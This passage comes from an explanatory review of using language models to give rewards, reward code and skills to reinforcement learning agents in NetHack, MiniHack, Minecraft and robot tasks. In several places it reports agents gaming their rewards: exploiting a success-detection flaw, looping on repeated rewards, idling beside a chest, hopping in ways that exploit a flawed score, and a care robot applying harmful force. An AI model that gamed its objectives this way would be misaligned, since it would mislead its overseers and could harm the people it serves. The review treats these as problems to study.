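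The agent maximises α₁r_int + α₂e, where r_int is the reward learned from the language model's judgements, e is the task reward, and the weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between them. If α₂ is 0, the agent learns from the judgements alone. The agent doesn't query the language model during play, so training can run at about 20,000 steps per second.

### Why judging is easier than acting

A language model can rate the NetHack message "The door opens." above "It's solid stone." even if it can't identify the command that opens a door. An RL agent can learn the command by trial and error if it is rewarded for opening doors. Klissarov and colleagues also tried having the language model choose the actions in NetHack, and it made no progress, though they did little to refine its prompts.

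Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared acting with judging more widely, on web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o chose actions directly, helped by worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. Weaker open models only compared observations, and RL agents learned from the resulting rewards. Choosing actions directly worked as well as learning from these rewards on the web tasks, where the actions are close to ordinary language, but did poorly in the other three domains.

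One test suggests that this is partly because the language model understood the commands poorly. The researchers showed it a situation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next, the real one or one drawn at random. They also showed it the situations before and after an action, and asked it to tell the real action from a random one. It did relatively poorly at both, although it didn't need this knowledge to supply useful rewards. There must be another cause too, because the model failed at Wordle for some other reason. Models that act directly have improved since, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, so the gap is probably narrower now.

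The same study tested different ways of getting a reward from a language model. Asking it for comparisons was the only method that worked in all four domains. Asking for a number worked nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack. Rewards based on the similarity between a goal and an observation did worst overall, consistent with the failures of similarity matching in Crafter. Rewards written as code did well only where the environment exposed suitable variables.

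Judging still requires some knowledge of the domain. On one robot task, sweeping an object into a hole, an agent trained with rewards from a small vision-language model succeeded only 15% of the time. Training that model on about 100 captioned images of the task improved the agent's results considerably. It also hardly affected the model's general abilities, most of which were lost when the model was instead trained to choose the robot's actions.

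### Rewards for events that lead somewhere

Motif's reward model gives some of its highest rewards to the messages "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and "With great effort you move the boulder." These events matter because they usually come before an achievement, such as finding a new room with gold in it. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory and point out that people who train agents by hand also reward behaviour for where it is likely to lead. A novelty bonus, by contrast, rewards the agent when it reaches the new room, and the agent has to learn that opening the door was the useful step.

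Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. RL algorithms usually handle it with a value function, which estimates the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state. Suppose a skilled agent in DoorKey reaches the goal 40 steps after taking the key, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The state just after taking the key then has a value of about two thirds. An agent that has just started training has no such estimate. It has to reach the goal many times before value spreads back step by step from the goal to the key. A reward for taking the key gives the agent that information immediately.

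In the 2024 study, Klissarov and colleagues observed this in a grid world with a key and a door. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, and agents trained on it succeeded in a fraction of the steps needed by agents rewarded only at the goal. The researchers also compared learned rewards with the value functions of RL agents at different stages of training. The correlation grew stronger as the agents improved, and it was stronger than the correlation between the value functions and the task reward. For a nearly optimal Wordle program, it was almost perfect. A language model's judgement can therefore replace an estimate that an agent would otherwise need long experience to form.

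The judgements are rougher than these correlations suggest. Llama 2 preferred a message that began "There is a staircase up here" and also mentioned an orcish helmet to one about hitting solid stone, partly because it took the stairs as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, although in NetHack the message means that they lead up. The choice was still sensible, because the helmet is useful. Some errors also carry over into the reward. Klissarov and colleagues list "It's a wall." among the highly rewarded messages, and they noticed a general bias towards longer messages. They suspected that this bias lowers the quality of the reward, but did not measure by how much.

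### Results in NetHack

On the score task, agents that learned only from the judgements scored higher than agents that learned from the score itself, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to a style of play centred on survival. Agents that learned from both the judgements and the score did better still. Adding any of three kinds of novelty bonus to the score did not clearly improve on the score alone.

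The score still influenced those agents' training indirectly, because the messages came from games played by agents that were learning to raise it, and the hint in the prompt mentions it. But the reward never included the score, so the result shows that training on a language model's opinion of a game's messages can work better than training on the game's official reward.

The staircase tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches a certain dungeon level. For level 2, Motif's agents learned faster than the others, but agents with the two-network novelty bonus ended up with a higher success rate. Random exploration finds the first staircase often enough that guidance adds little in the long run. For levels 3 and 4, neither agents with the task reward alone nor agents with the novelty bonus ever succeeded. Motif's agents made substantial progress on both levels using the judgements alone,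 and more when they also received the task reward. They also reached a success rate of about 30% on the Oracle task, though mostly by exploiting a flaw in how the game's software detects success.

Agents scored highest when the reward for the score and the reward from the judgements had about equal weight. As Klissarov and colleagues increased the weight on the score, performance fell until it matched that of agents without any judgements.

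### What the reward depends on

Larger language models gave better rewards. On the task of reaching level 3, the agent's success rate rose with the size of the Llama 2 model used, from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. Knowledge of the game is also necessary. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model from Google, described NetHack as a first-person shooter, and Klissarov and colleagues did not use it as a judge.

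They also removed the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, so the language model had to judge what good play is without it. Agents that learned only from these judgements still did well on the score task, and restoring the hint improved their scores significantly. The model's general knowledge was therefore enough to produce a useful reward, and a person who knows the game can improve that reward by adding a hint, without writing code.

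The division by N(m)³ was essential because agents got stuck in loops without it. The language model favoured messages about finding armour and weapons, which is reasonable because picking up equipment is standard strategy. But the agent could not use these items with the actions available in the score task, so it kept returning to them to collect the same reward. ELLM needed its once-per-game rule for the same reason. In both systems, the language model's judgement of an event does not account for how often it has already happened.

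In the 2024 study, Klissarov and colleagues moved this rule into the prompt. They showed the language model two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, and told it to avoid sequences with a lot of repetition. Agents then did about as well in NetHack without the count. This worked only if the reward model could see past observations and the language model kept judging new material as the agent learned. When all the judgements were collected in advance, performance collapsed.

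Motif needed less data than it used. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the messages from the highest-scoring games, or from both the best and worst games, performance changed little as long as about 100,000 pairs remained. With a few tens of thousands, it collapsed. Those smaller sets were also the least varied or came from the weakest players, so the experiment does not separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

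### Learning the reward during play

Motif's messages were collected over a billion steps of play by agents that already had a fairly dense reward, the game score. Such data is hard to collect in an environment where the only reward is rare. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ONI, which learns the reward and the policy at the same time from the agent's own messages.

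ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack in parallel. As the agents play, a program sends messages from the game to a language model on a separate machine, taking the newest first. Play continues without waiting for the answers, so the system keeps 80% to 95% of its normal speed. During two billion steps of play, which took 19 to 20 hours, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 judged about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

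Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the answers into a reward:

- **Retrieval.** The language model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and a table stores the labels. The agent earns 1 for a message that the table lists as helpful and 0 for any other, including messages that nobody has labelled yet.
- **Classification.** A network learns to predict the labels, and the agent earns 1 if it gives a message more than a 50% chance of being helpful. This also covers messages that the language model hasn't seen.
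- **Ranking.** The language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif, and the reward can take any value.

All three methods divide the reward by N(m)³. The prompt for the two labelling methods contains more guidance than Motif's, including four labelled examples. One example explains that hearing someone count money is a helpful sign because it means gold is near.

Classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching levels 3 and 4, and fell somewhat short of it on the Oracle task. When agents had no task reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored). The prepared dataset was therefore unnecessary, at least in NetHack. Retrieval did almost as well as classification, and ranking did no better. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because their agents rarely get beyond the early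 game, where the same few messages keep appearing and a simple yes or no is enough.

The same explanation would account for two other findings. The researchers ran Motif with both the 8-billion and the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 and saw no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks, whereas Klissarov and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the largest Llama 2 model on the Oracle task. By 2024, a small model could apparently judge early-game messages well enough that a larger one brought no improvement. Running the language model on four graphics processors instead of one also produced many more labels without improving the agents. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval performed much worse but classification did not.

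The most surprising result came from a crude version of ELLM that uses no language model judgements. It adds up standard word vectors for each message and rewards the agent according to how similar the sum is to the same sum for Motif's hint. With the reward divided by N(m)³, this method came close to Motif and ONI on most tasks, but it failed on the three tasks where the researchers tested it without the division. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from roughly picking out messages about killing, gold and stairs, and then discounting repeats.

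Zheng and colleagues showed a weakness of the word-matching method by giving it two opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The instructions share most of their words, and the resulting agents behaved almost identically. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. Judgement by a language model was therefore worth the extra computation when the instruction also said what to avoid.

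### Judging images

Few environments print messages about what has just happened. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) does without them by showing GPT-4 pairs of images and asking which is more interesting. The images came from an agent exploring without a task reward, for 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. MiniHack is a set of small tasks built from NetHack, and in Robodesk a simulated robot arm can reach drawers, buttons and blocks. The rest of the reward training follows Motif.

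Counting repeats is harder with images, because hardly any two are identical. SENSEI instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. The agent trains several networks to predict what will happen next, and the bonus depends on u, the amount by which their predictions differ. The agent earns s + βu, where s is the predicted interest of the state. The weight β is small in dull states, so that the agent looks for something interesting. Once s passes a threshold, β rises so that the agent tries new things there. For example, the agent first walks to the key and then experiments until it picks the key up.

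In a MiniHack task with a locked chest, agents that received only the interest reward often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it without opening it. Standing there with the key earned a reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the game. If a state gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, far more than the one-time reward for opening the chest. With the uncertainty bonus, agents opened the chest much more often.

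SENSEI's agents also touched most of the objects on the robot's desk more often than agents that explored for novelty or uncertainty alone, although Sancaktar and colleagues ran this comparison only three times per method. In a MiniHack task with a key and a locked room, agents that had first explored in this way later learned to reach the exit in roughly a hundredth of the steps that PPO needed. Part of that gain comes from SENSEI's learned model of the environment, which PPO lacks, but SENSEI also beat an agent that had such a model and no early exploration.

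Unlike game messages, images can fail to show the important object. When the robot's arm blocked the view, GPT-4's judgements got worse, and the researchers had to give it pictures from a second camera.

### Paying for progress

The agent beside the chest shows the danger of treating something like a value function as a reward. A high value means that a state is a good place to continue from, but a reward for being there gives the agent a reason to stay. One solution is to pay for changes in value instead. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a reward model on a vision-language model's comparisons of images, as before, but use its output as a potential Φ(s), a rating of how close state s is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

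F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If walking to the chest raises the potential from 0.3 to 0.8 and γ is 0.99, the agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.492 for getting there. For each step it then stands still, it receives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008.

Over a whole episode, the extra rewards cancel almost completely. The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the discounted second step, and so on, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where T is the last step. Setting the potential of final states to zero leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. The same policies are therefore best with or without the extra reward, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, although wrong judgements from the language model can still slow learning.

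Müller and Kudenko used small vision-language models whose judgements were often wrong. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, the model was right about 48% to 59% of the time. Always choosing the image in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. The model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, another model was right 60% to 75% of the time. Agents still learned faster than with the task reward alone on all five tasks where the judge did better than chance, and slightly faster on the two where it did not. When the researchers replaced the judge with a program that was wrong every time, agents started slowly but still learned the task.

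RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, applies the Motif recipe to images and a written goal. In a comparison, adding its rewards directly to the task reward helped about as much as the potential did on two of the five tasks and interfered with learning on the other three. However, because the extra rewards from a potential cancel, they can't teach an agent anything lasting without a task reward. Some of Motif's agents learned NetHack without seeing the score, which they could not have done with rewards from a potential.

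*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress differently, using a second network trained on the same comparisons to predict which of two images is closer to the goal. During the agent's training, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The agent receives 1 if the network predicts that the newer image is closer, −1 if it predicts that the older one is, and 0 if the prediction is uncertain or changes when the images are swapped. The final reward is the average of this number and an ordinary Motif-style reward for the current image.

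Comparing successive states can express tasks that rating individual states cannot. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to walk clockwise around a ring. No set of ratings can rise at every step, because the agent returns to where it started, but agents learned the task from comparisons between successive positions. Allowing progress all the way around a loop also removes the guarantee that Müller and Kudenko rely on. If the network wrongly scores every step around some loop as progress, an agent can collect rewards there forever.

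On six simpler control tasks, both VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F succeeded every time. The table gives success rates for four harder tasks in Minecraft, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge for both methods. CLIP rewards the similarity between the image and the written goal, and the last column shows results for a detailed reward that a person wrote using the game's internal data.

| Task | Correct judgements | CLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Reward written by a person |
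|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

Each figure comes from three training runs, with the best version of the agent from each run tested on five games, so small differences mean little. The learned reward clearly beat the written one only at milking cows. Its advantage over RL-VLM-F was more consistent.

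Chen and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model about progress at every step. This was slower and produced worse agents than using the small network trained on the same model's answers. A network fitted to thousands of noisy judgements averages out many of the mistakes that would reach an agent given each answer directly. Fitting a network to the judgements is also why ONI's classifier did better than its table of stored labels when labels were scarce.

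Other recent work changes what the judge compares. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, have the judge rank several images at once, so that one answer about four images contains six comparisons. The probability of a ranking is a product of Bradley–Terry-like terms, one for choosing the best image from the full set, one for choosing the next best from the rest, and so on. They found this a competitive way to learn rewards. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, have the judge compare videos, and add the learned reward to a reward formula written by a model. Their combination outperformed existing methods on ten simulated and five real robot tasks.

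Methods like RL-VLM-F struggle with states that look alike, according to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). For example, a gripper touching a handle can look nearly the same as one that stops just short of it. Some researchers have trained specialised reward models on robot data to deal with this, but *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) points out that these typically need large datasets, many examples of failure or a separate training stage. In its own method, the vision-language model only checks whether the agent has succeeded, without any further training, and the agent has to learn how to succeed through exploration.

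## Reward functions written as code by a language model

A language model can write the reward function as a short program. The model receives a description of the task and the names of the variables that the simulator exposes, such as positions and speeds, and returns code that computes a reward from them at each step. This automates the work of the designer who set DoorKey's extra rewards by hand. People can also read every term in the program, whereas nobody can inspect a reward network like Motif's and see why opening a door gives a reward of 1.2.

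### A reward for putting a cup on a shelf

This invented program rewards a robot arm for placing a cup on a shelf. Distances are in metres and tilt is in degrees. An attempt ends when the cup hits the floor or the robot lets go of it on the shelf.

```python
def reward(hand, cup, spot, tilt, on_floor, on_shelf, released):
    reach   = 0.2 * exp(-5 * distance(hand, cup))
    carry   = 0.5 * exp(-5 * distance(cup, spot))
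    upright = -0.3 * tilt / 90
    drop    = -5 if on_floor else 0
    placed  = 10 if on_shelf and released else 0
    return reach + carry + upright + drop + placed
```

- **reach** pays 0.2 per step when the hand is at the cup, 0.12 when it is 10 centimetres away and almost nothing from a metre away.
- **carry** pays up to 0.5 per step as the cup gets closer to its spot on the shelf.
- **upright** costs nothing while the cup stands straight and 0.3 per step when it lies on its side.
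- **drop** costs 5 if the cup lands on the floor.
- **placed** pays 10 once the cup is on the shelf and the hand has let go.

The choice of reward terms reflects the common-sense knowledge that a cup may contain something, that it can break, and that the job isn't finished until the hand releases it. The numbers in the reward function have to be tuned, because text about cups doesn't determine them.

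The sizes of the rewards still matter a great deal. An agent that holds the cup at the right spot and never lets go earns up to 0.7 per step. With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, this adds up to a discounted total of up to 70, while letting go earns 10 once. The agent therefore earns more by standing still, like SENSEI's agent beside the chest. Raising the last reward from 10 to 100 would fix this without changing the common-sense knowledge in the reward function.

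### How Eureka searches for a reward

People usually find such numbers by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the process with GPT-4. The agent learns from a reward R, while a separate task score F measures what the designer wants, such as whether a cabinet door is open. The aim is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that results from training with R.

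One round of the search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines its variables, and writes 16 reward functions. Some of them don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
2. An RL algorithm trains a policy with each working reward, and a program measures the policy's task score.
3. The program selects the reward whose policy scored highest. It then lists the value of each term in that reward, along with the task score, at regular points during training.
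4. GPT-4 receives the selected code and these figures, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, which took up to 80 training runs per search and 400 per task.

The list of values, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, helps GPT-4 find the faulty term. For the cup, it would show "carry" near its maximum and "placed" stuck at 0. In a real example with a simulated humanoid, the reward for upright posture stayed near 3.3 throughout training while the reward for speed climbed above 200. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

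### Comparison with rewards written by experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as balancing a pole, hovering with a quadcopter, opening a cabinet and running. The other 20 used a pair of human-like robot hands, for example to open scissors or pour from a kettle. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that RL researchers had written for these benchmarks. Agents were trained on both kinds of reward with the same RL algorithm, using settings that suited the researchers' rewards.

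Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The paper reports that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure apparently includes ties, because it equals these 24 tasks out of 29. The average improvement was 52%, after the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme results.

Eureka's rewards were worse than the experts' on average in the first round and surpassed them only after revision. Its search also used the same task score as the final comparison, and there is no sign that the experts had 80 training runs to tune each reward. The result is therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 can do with a large automatic search than of how good its first attempts are.

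In one experiment, the experts' reward for pouring from a kettle led to success in 11% of attempts. When Eureka started from that reward, a single round raised success to 91%. The new code used the same distances between hands, kettle and bucket, and changed only how they were scaled and weighted. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, the language model helps mainly by revising the scaling and weights, and its common sense adds little to what designers already know.

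Eureka also helped train an agent in a new skill, spinning a pen in a simulated hand. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then practised a fixed sequence of positions with the same reward. It completed many spins in a row, whereas an agent that started with the sequence didn't complete any.

### What the search needs

The simulator has to expose the variables that the reward depends on. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning behaviour at several levels, notes that reward code requires a symbolic representation of the environment. A program can easily compute the distance between a cup and a shelf from their coordinates, but not from a camera image.

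Training uses most of the compute. One Eureka search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors, with a simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) skips RL training and has the language model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. This takes much less compute but performs less well on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

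Eureka also needs a task score, which is hard to define for something like running naturally. *RDA* (2026) replaces this score with a vision-language model that judges from images how well the trained agent has done the task. Agents trained with RDA's rewards succeeded at least as often as those trained with human-written or Eureka rewards, and they followed instructions more closely. Each candidate reward function still needs a full training run.

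Researchers have proposed many other changes to Eureka's procedure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on four sets of simulated tasks, with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three sets, and *RDA* did best on the fourth. The other methods did not differ consistently. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped. One was keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version.

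That study also shows that the result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck. In one Eureka round on a button-pressing task, all eight generated rewards ran without errors, but the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the weights.

### What people notice when they read the code

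Generated rewards are often easier to read than human ones. For a task where two hands push two blocks, the human experts' code is full of disabled lines from earlier attempts, while GPT-4's has named terms with a comment on each. But GPT-4's code measures the distance from a single object to both targets, although the task description mentions two blocks. This kind of mismatch is easier to find in tidy code if someone compares the code with the task.

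Labels can also mislead. In one of Eureka's examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position, and GPT-4 adds an "angular velocity penalty" to discourage fast spinning. If v is the speed of rotation, the code subtracts

exp(−10(v − 5)) when v is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

The minus sign before the 10 makes the penalty shrink as the object's speed rises further above the limit. At a speed of 5.1 the agent loses 0.37, but at 6 it loses less than 0.0001. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so there was no reason for the search to reject the new version. Ma and colleagues present this version as an example of GPT-4 using feedback to improve a reward, without commenting on the mistake.

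Human review worked better when a person watched the agent as well as reading the code. In another experiment, a person gave GPT-4 comments in everyday language instead of the automatic figures as it wrote rewards for a running humanoid. The first reward, mainly for forward speed, made the humanoid move in squat jumps. After the person objected, GPT-4 added a reward for alternating legs, and the humanoid waddled with its body close to the ground. The third version, which penalised a low body, made it hop on one foot.

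The term for alternating legs may have contributed to the hopping. It rewards any difference between two joint readings, so an agent can earn it without alternating its legs. The person didn't mention this, but noticed that the fourth version had lost the penalty for a low body and asked for it back. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred the final runner to the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, even though the final runner was slightly slower.

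People watching videos of a trained agent can miss harmful behavior, because video barely shows force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned from generated rewards to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. When two of the researchers rated videos for task completion, their ratings correlated strongly with the task score on simple arm tasks (0.78) but weakly on the care tasks (0.36).

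Sometimes the task score itself is flawed. On humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the maximum score, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well. A search that relies on such a score will select rewards that produce this kind of behaviour, even when the code looks sensible.

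### Generated rewards on real robots

Straining the motors can damage a real robot but not a simulated one. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore prompted GPT-4 to include reward terms for safety, such as smooth and stable movement. They also randomly varied physical properties such as friction during training, so that small differences between simulation and reality would affect the policies less. GPT-4 chose how much to vary each property, within limits that an earlier policy could handle.

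They tested the results on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Varied physics in training | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without the safety instruction | None | 0 |
| Eureka, with the safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| Eureka, with the safety instruction | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
| Eureka, with the safety instruction | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
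| Eureka, with the safety instruction | Chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instruction explains why the robot walked in one case and not the other. With physics settings chosen by people, the generated reward did about as well as the human one, so the advantage over the human design came mostly from GPT-4's choice of physics settings. The average is a fairer figure than the best version's result, because the researchers could identify the best version only by testing all 16 on the robot. The same method trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had written a reward. In the laboratory, it stayed on for 15 seconds on average.

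Reward code that looks sensible can still fail on real data. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests generated rewards on recordings of a real robot controlled by a person. When a language model wrote the rewards unaided, they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the paper's causal model guided the code, this rose to about 96.5%. The test covers only ranking, and no robot learned from these rewards.

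With current models, reward code seems to work best alongside an example of the desired movement. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra on 19 tasks with four simulated robots, and 57 people rated videos of the results. A Eureka-inspired search that revised only the reward received an average rating of 2.10. When the model first designed a reference movement for the agent to imitate, the average was 3.60. It rose to 3.97 when the model could revise both the movement and the reward after watching the agent try, with at most three training runs per task.

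On a handstand task, the reward-only agent lifted its rear legs and then failed, while the agent with a revised reference movement succeeded. A reference movement shows the agent how to do a task, which is hard to express as a sum of distances and speeds. GPT-6 Astra created reference movements in 16 of the 19 tasks when Li and colleagues gave it no instructions about method. They also built one of the robots, a small gorilla with eight motors, and it walked and waved using policies trained only in simulation. They report no success rates for the physical robot.

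Current models can also write the program that controls a robot, without training a policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such work, describes programs that Claude Opus 5.5 developed on two real robot arms. The finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks without further help from the model. Such programs usually call ready-made functions for recognising objects, grasping and moving. Reward code will therefore probably remain most useful for movements that these functions don't yet cover, such as balancing on a ball.

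## Skills defined and combined by a language model

The grasping and moving functions that such robot programs call are skills, which are reusable policies for one kind of behaviour. If an agent already has skills, a language model can guide it by choosing among a few named ones, such as fetching a key, and the chosen skill produces the keystrokes.

### How skills start and stop

The standard formal version of a skill in RL is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts:

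- an initiation function I(s), which is 1 if the skill may start in state s and 0 if it may not
- a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each low-level action a while the skill is running
- a termination function β(s), which is 1 if the skill stops in state s and 0 if it continues

A separate policy chooses a skill whose initiation function is 1. That skill acts until its termination function reaches 1, and then the separate policy chooses again. In DoorKey, a skill for opening the door might start only when the agent holds the key. Its policy would move the agent to the door, turn the agent to face it and give the open command. The skill would stop once the door is open, or after 50 steps.

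Skills make the search for a reward much shorter. Suppose the agent has three skills, for fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the green square. Choosing among them at random gives the right order once in 27 tries on average, far more often than random keystrokes would succeed. But someone has to build or train the skills first.

### SayCan: useful and possible

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) gives the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't use it. The paper's system, SayCan, therefore combines the language model's estimates of which actions would be useful with estimates of which actions the robot can carry out.

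The language model doesn't write a free answer. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and a program reads off the probability that the model gives to each description as the next step of a plan. It multiplies this by the probability that the robot would succeed at the skill from its current state:

score = P(description | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | state, skill)

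The second probability comes from RL. If training gives a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, and does not discount later rewards, the value of a state is the probability that the skill will succeed from there.

In this example with invented numbers, the robot has just heard about the spilled drink and can't see a sponge.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Robot's chance of success | Score |
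|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The language model alone would have selected "pick up the sponge". SayCan selects "find a sponge", runs that skill and adds it to the plan in the prompt. With a sponge in view, the chance of successfully picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the language model's probability for that skill to 0.80, giving it the highest score, 0.68. The loop continues until the highest-scoring option is "done".

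The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, which is usually close enough to the truth. It also treats the probability of a phrase as the chance that it names the right step. This second assumption is less reliable, because unusual wording can make a phrase improbable even when it names the right step.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks with a real robot. Accounting for the chance of success nearly doubled performance compared with methods that ignored it. Using a better language model also improved performance.

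The skills required a lot of human work. The researchers defined 551 of them, including picking up objects, opening drawers and moving around the kitchen. They trained some policies to imitate demonstrations and others with RL. The imitation policies moved more reliably, but the estimates of success came from RL. Three people watched a video of each attempt to supply the rewards, and the attempt counted as a success if two of them agreed that it had succeeded.

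### MaestroMotif: skills from written descriptions

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for most of this work. In its NetHack system, a person describes each skill in a sentence or two, and the Motif method turns the description into a reward. The researchers chose five skills.

| Skill | What the language model should prefer |
|---|---|
| Discoverer | Exploring, fighting and collecting items without leaving the current level |
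| Descender | Going down the dungeon as soon as possible |
| Ascender | Going up a level, whatever the consequences |
| Merchant | Negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them, but not stealing |
| Worshipper | Using altars to find out which items are cursed or blessed |

Building the agent takes four steps:

1. For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of moments from recorded games, and a reward model learns from its choices.
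2. The larger Llama 3.1 405B writes code for the rules that start and stop the skills. The Merchant and the Worshipper have their own starting conditions, and whichever skill is running stops as soon as one of these conditions holds.
3. The same model writes a program that selects skills during training. The agent explores each of the first few levels on its way down and then on its way back up, and the Merchant or Worshipper takes over when it can.
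4. RL trains all five skills in the same games. Each skill learns only from its own reward, with no game score or task reward.

Game messages alone gave the first step too little information, so Klissarov and colleagues also showed the language model the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how the situation had changed over the past 100 steps. Leaving out the levels cut performance to about 30% of what it had been.

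Once the agent is trained, a user can describe a new task, and the 405B model writes a new program for selecting skills. The model also writes a test for the program and may revise it up to three times. This process costs a few cents. The agent then plays without further training, and the language model doesn't choose its keystrokes.

The table compares success rates at reaching three places. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, reached by a staircase on one of levels 2 to 4. Minetown is deeper in the Mines, and the Delphi, where the Oracle lives, is on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon. Both the Motif agents and the agents that received the task reward and score trained separately for each task.

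| Method | Gnomish Mines | Delphi | Minetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaestroMotif | 46% | 29% | 7.2% |
| Language model choosing keystrokes | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| One Motif reward for the whole task | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Task reward plus game score | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif's prompts contain a lot of information about NetHack, which might have explained its lead. Klissarov and colleagues therefore gave the same information, including the program for selecting skills, to the two language-guided competitors. The model choosing keystrokes then reached the Mines in 0.3% of games, and the single-reward agent stayed at 9%. The extra information hardly helped either method, so MaestroMotif's advantage came from dividing the task into separately trained skills.

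The tests suited the skills, though. The same researchers chose both, and one test counts transactions with shopkeepers, which the Merchant skill is trained to make. They also changed the game to let the agent eat or drink a random item with one command, because the usual RL version doesn't let agents eat most of what they carry.

#### Tasks with several parts

Klissarov and colleagues then combined several requirements in one instruction:

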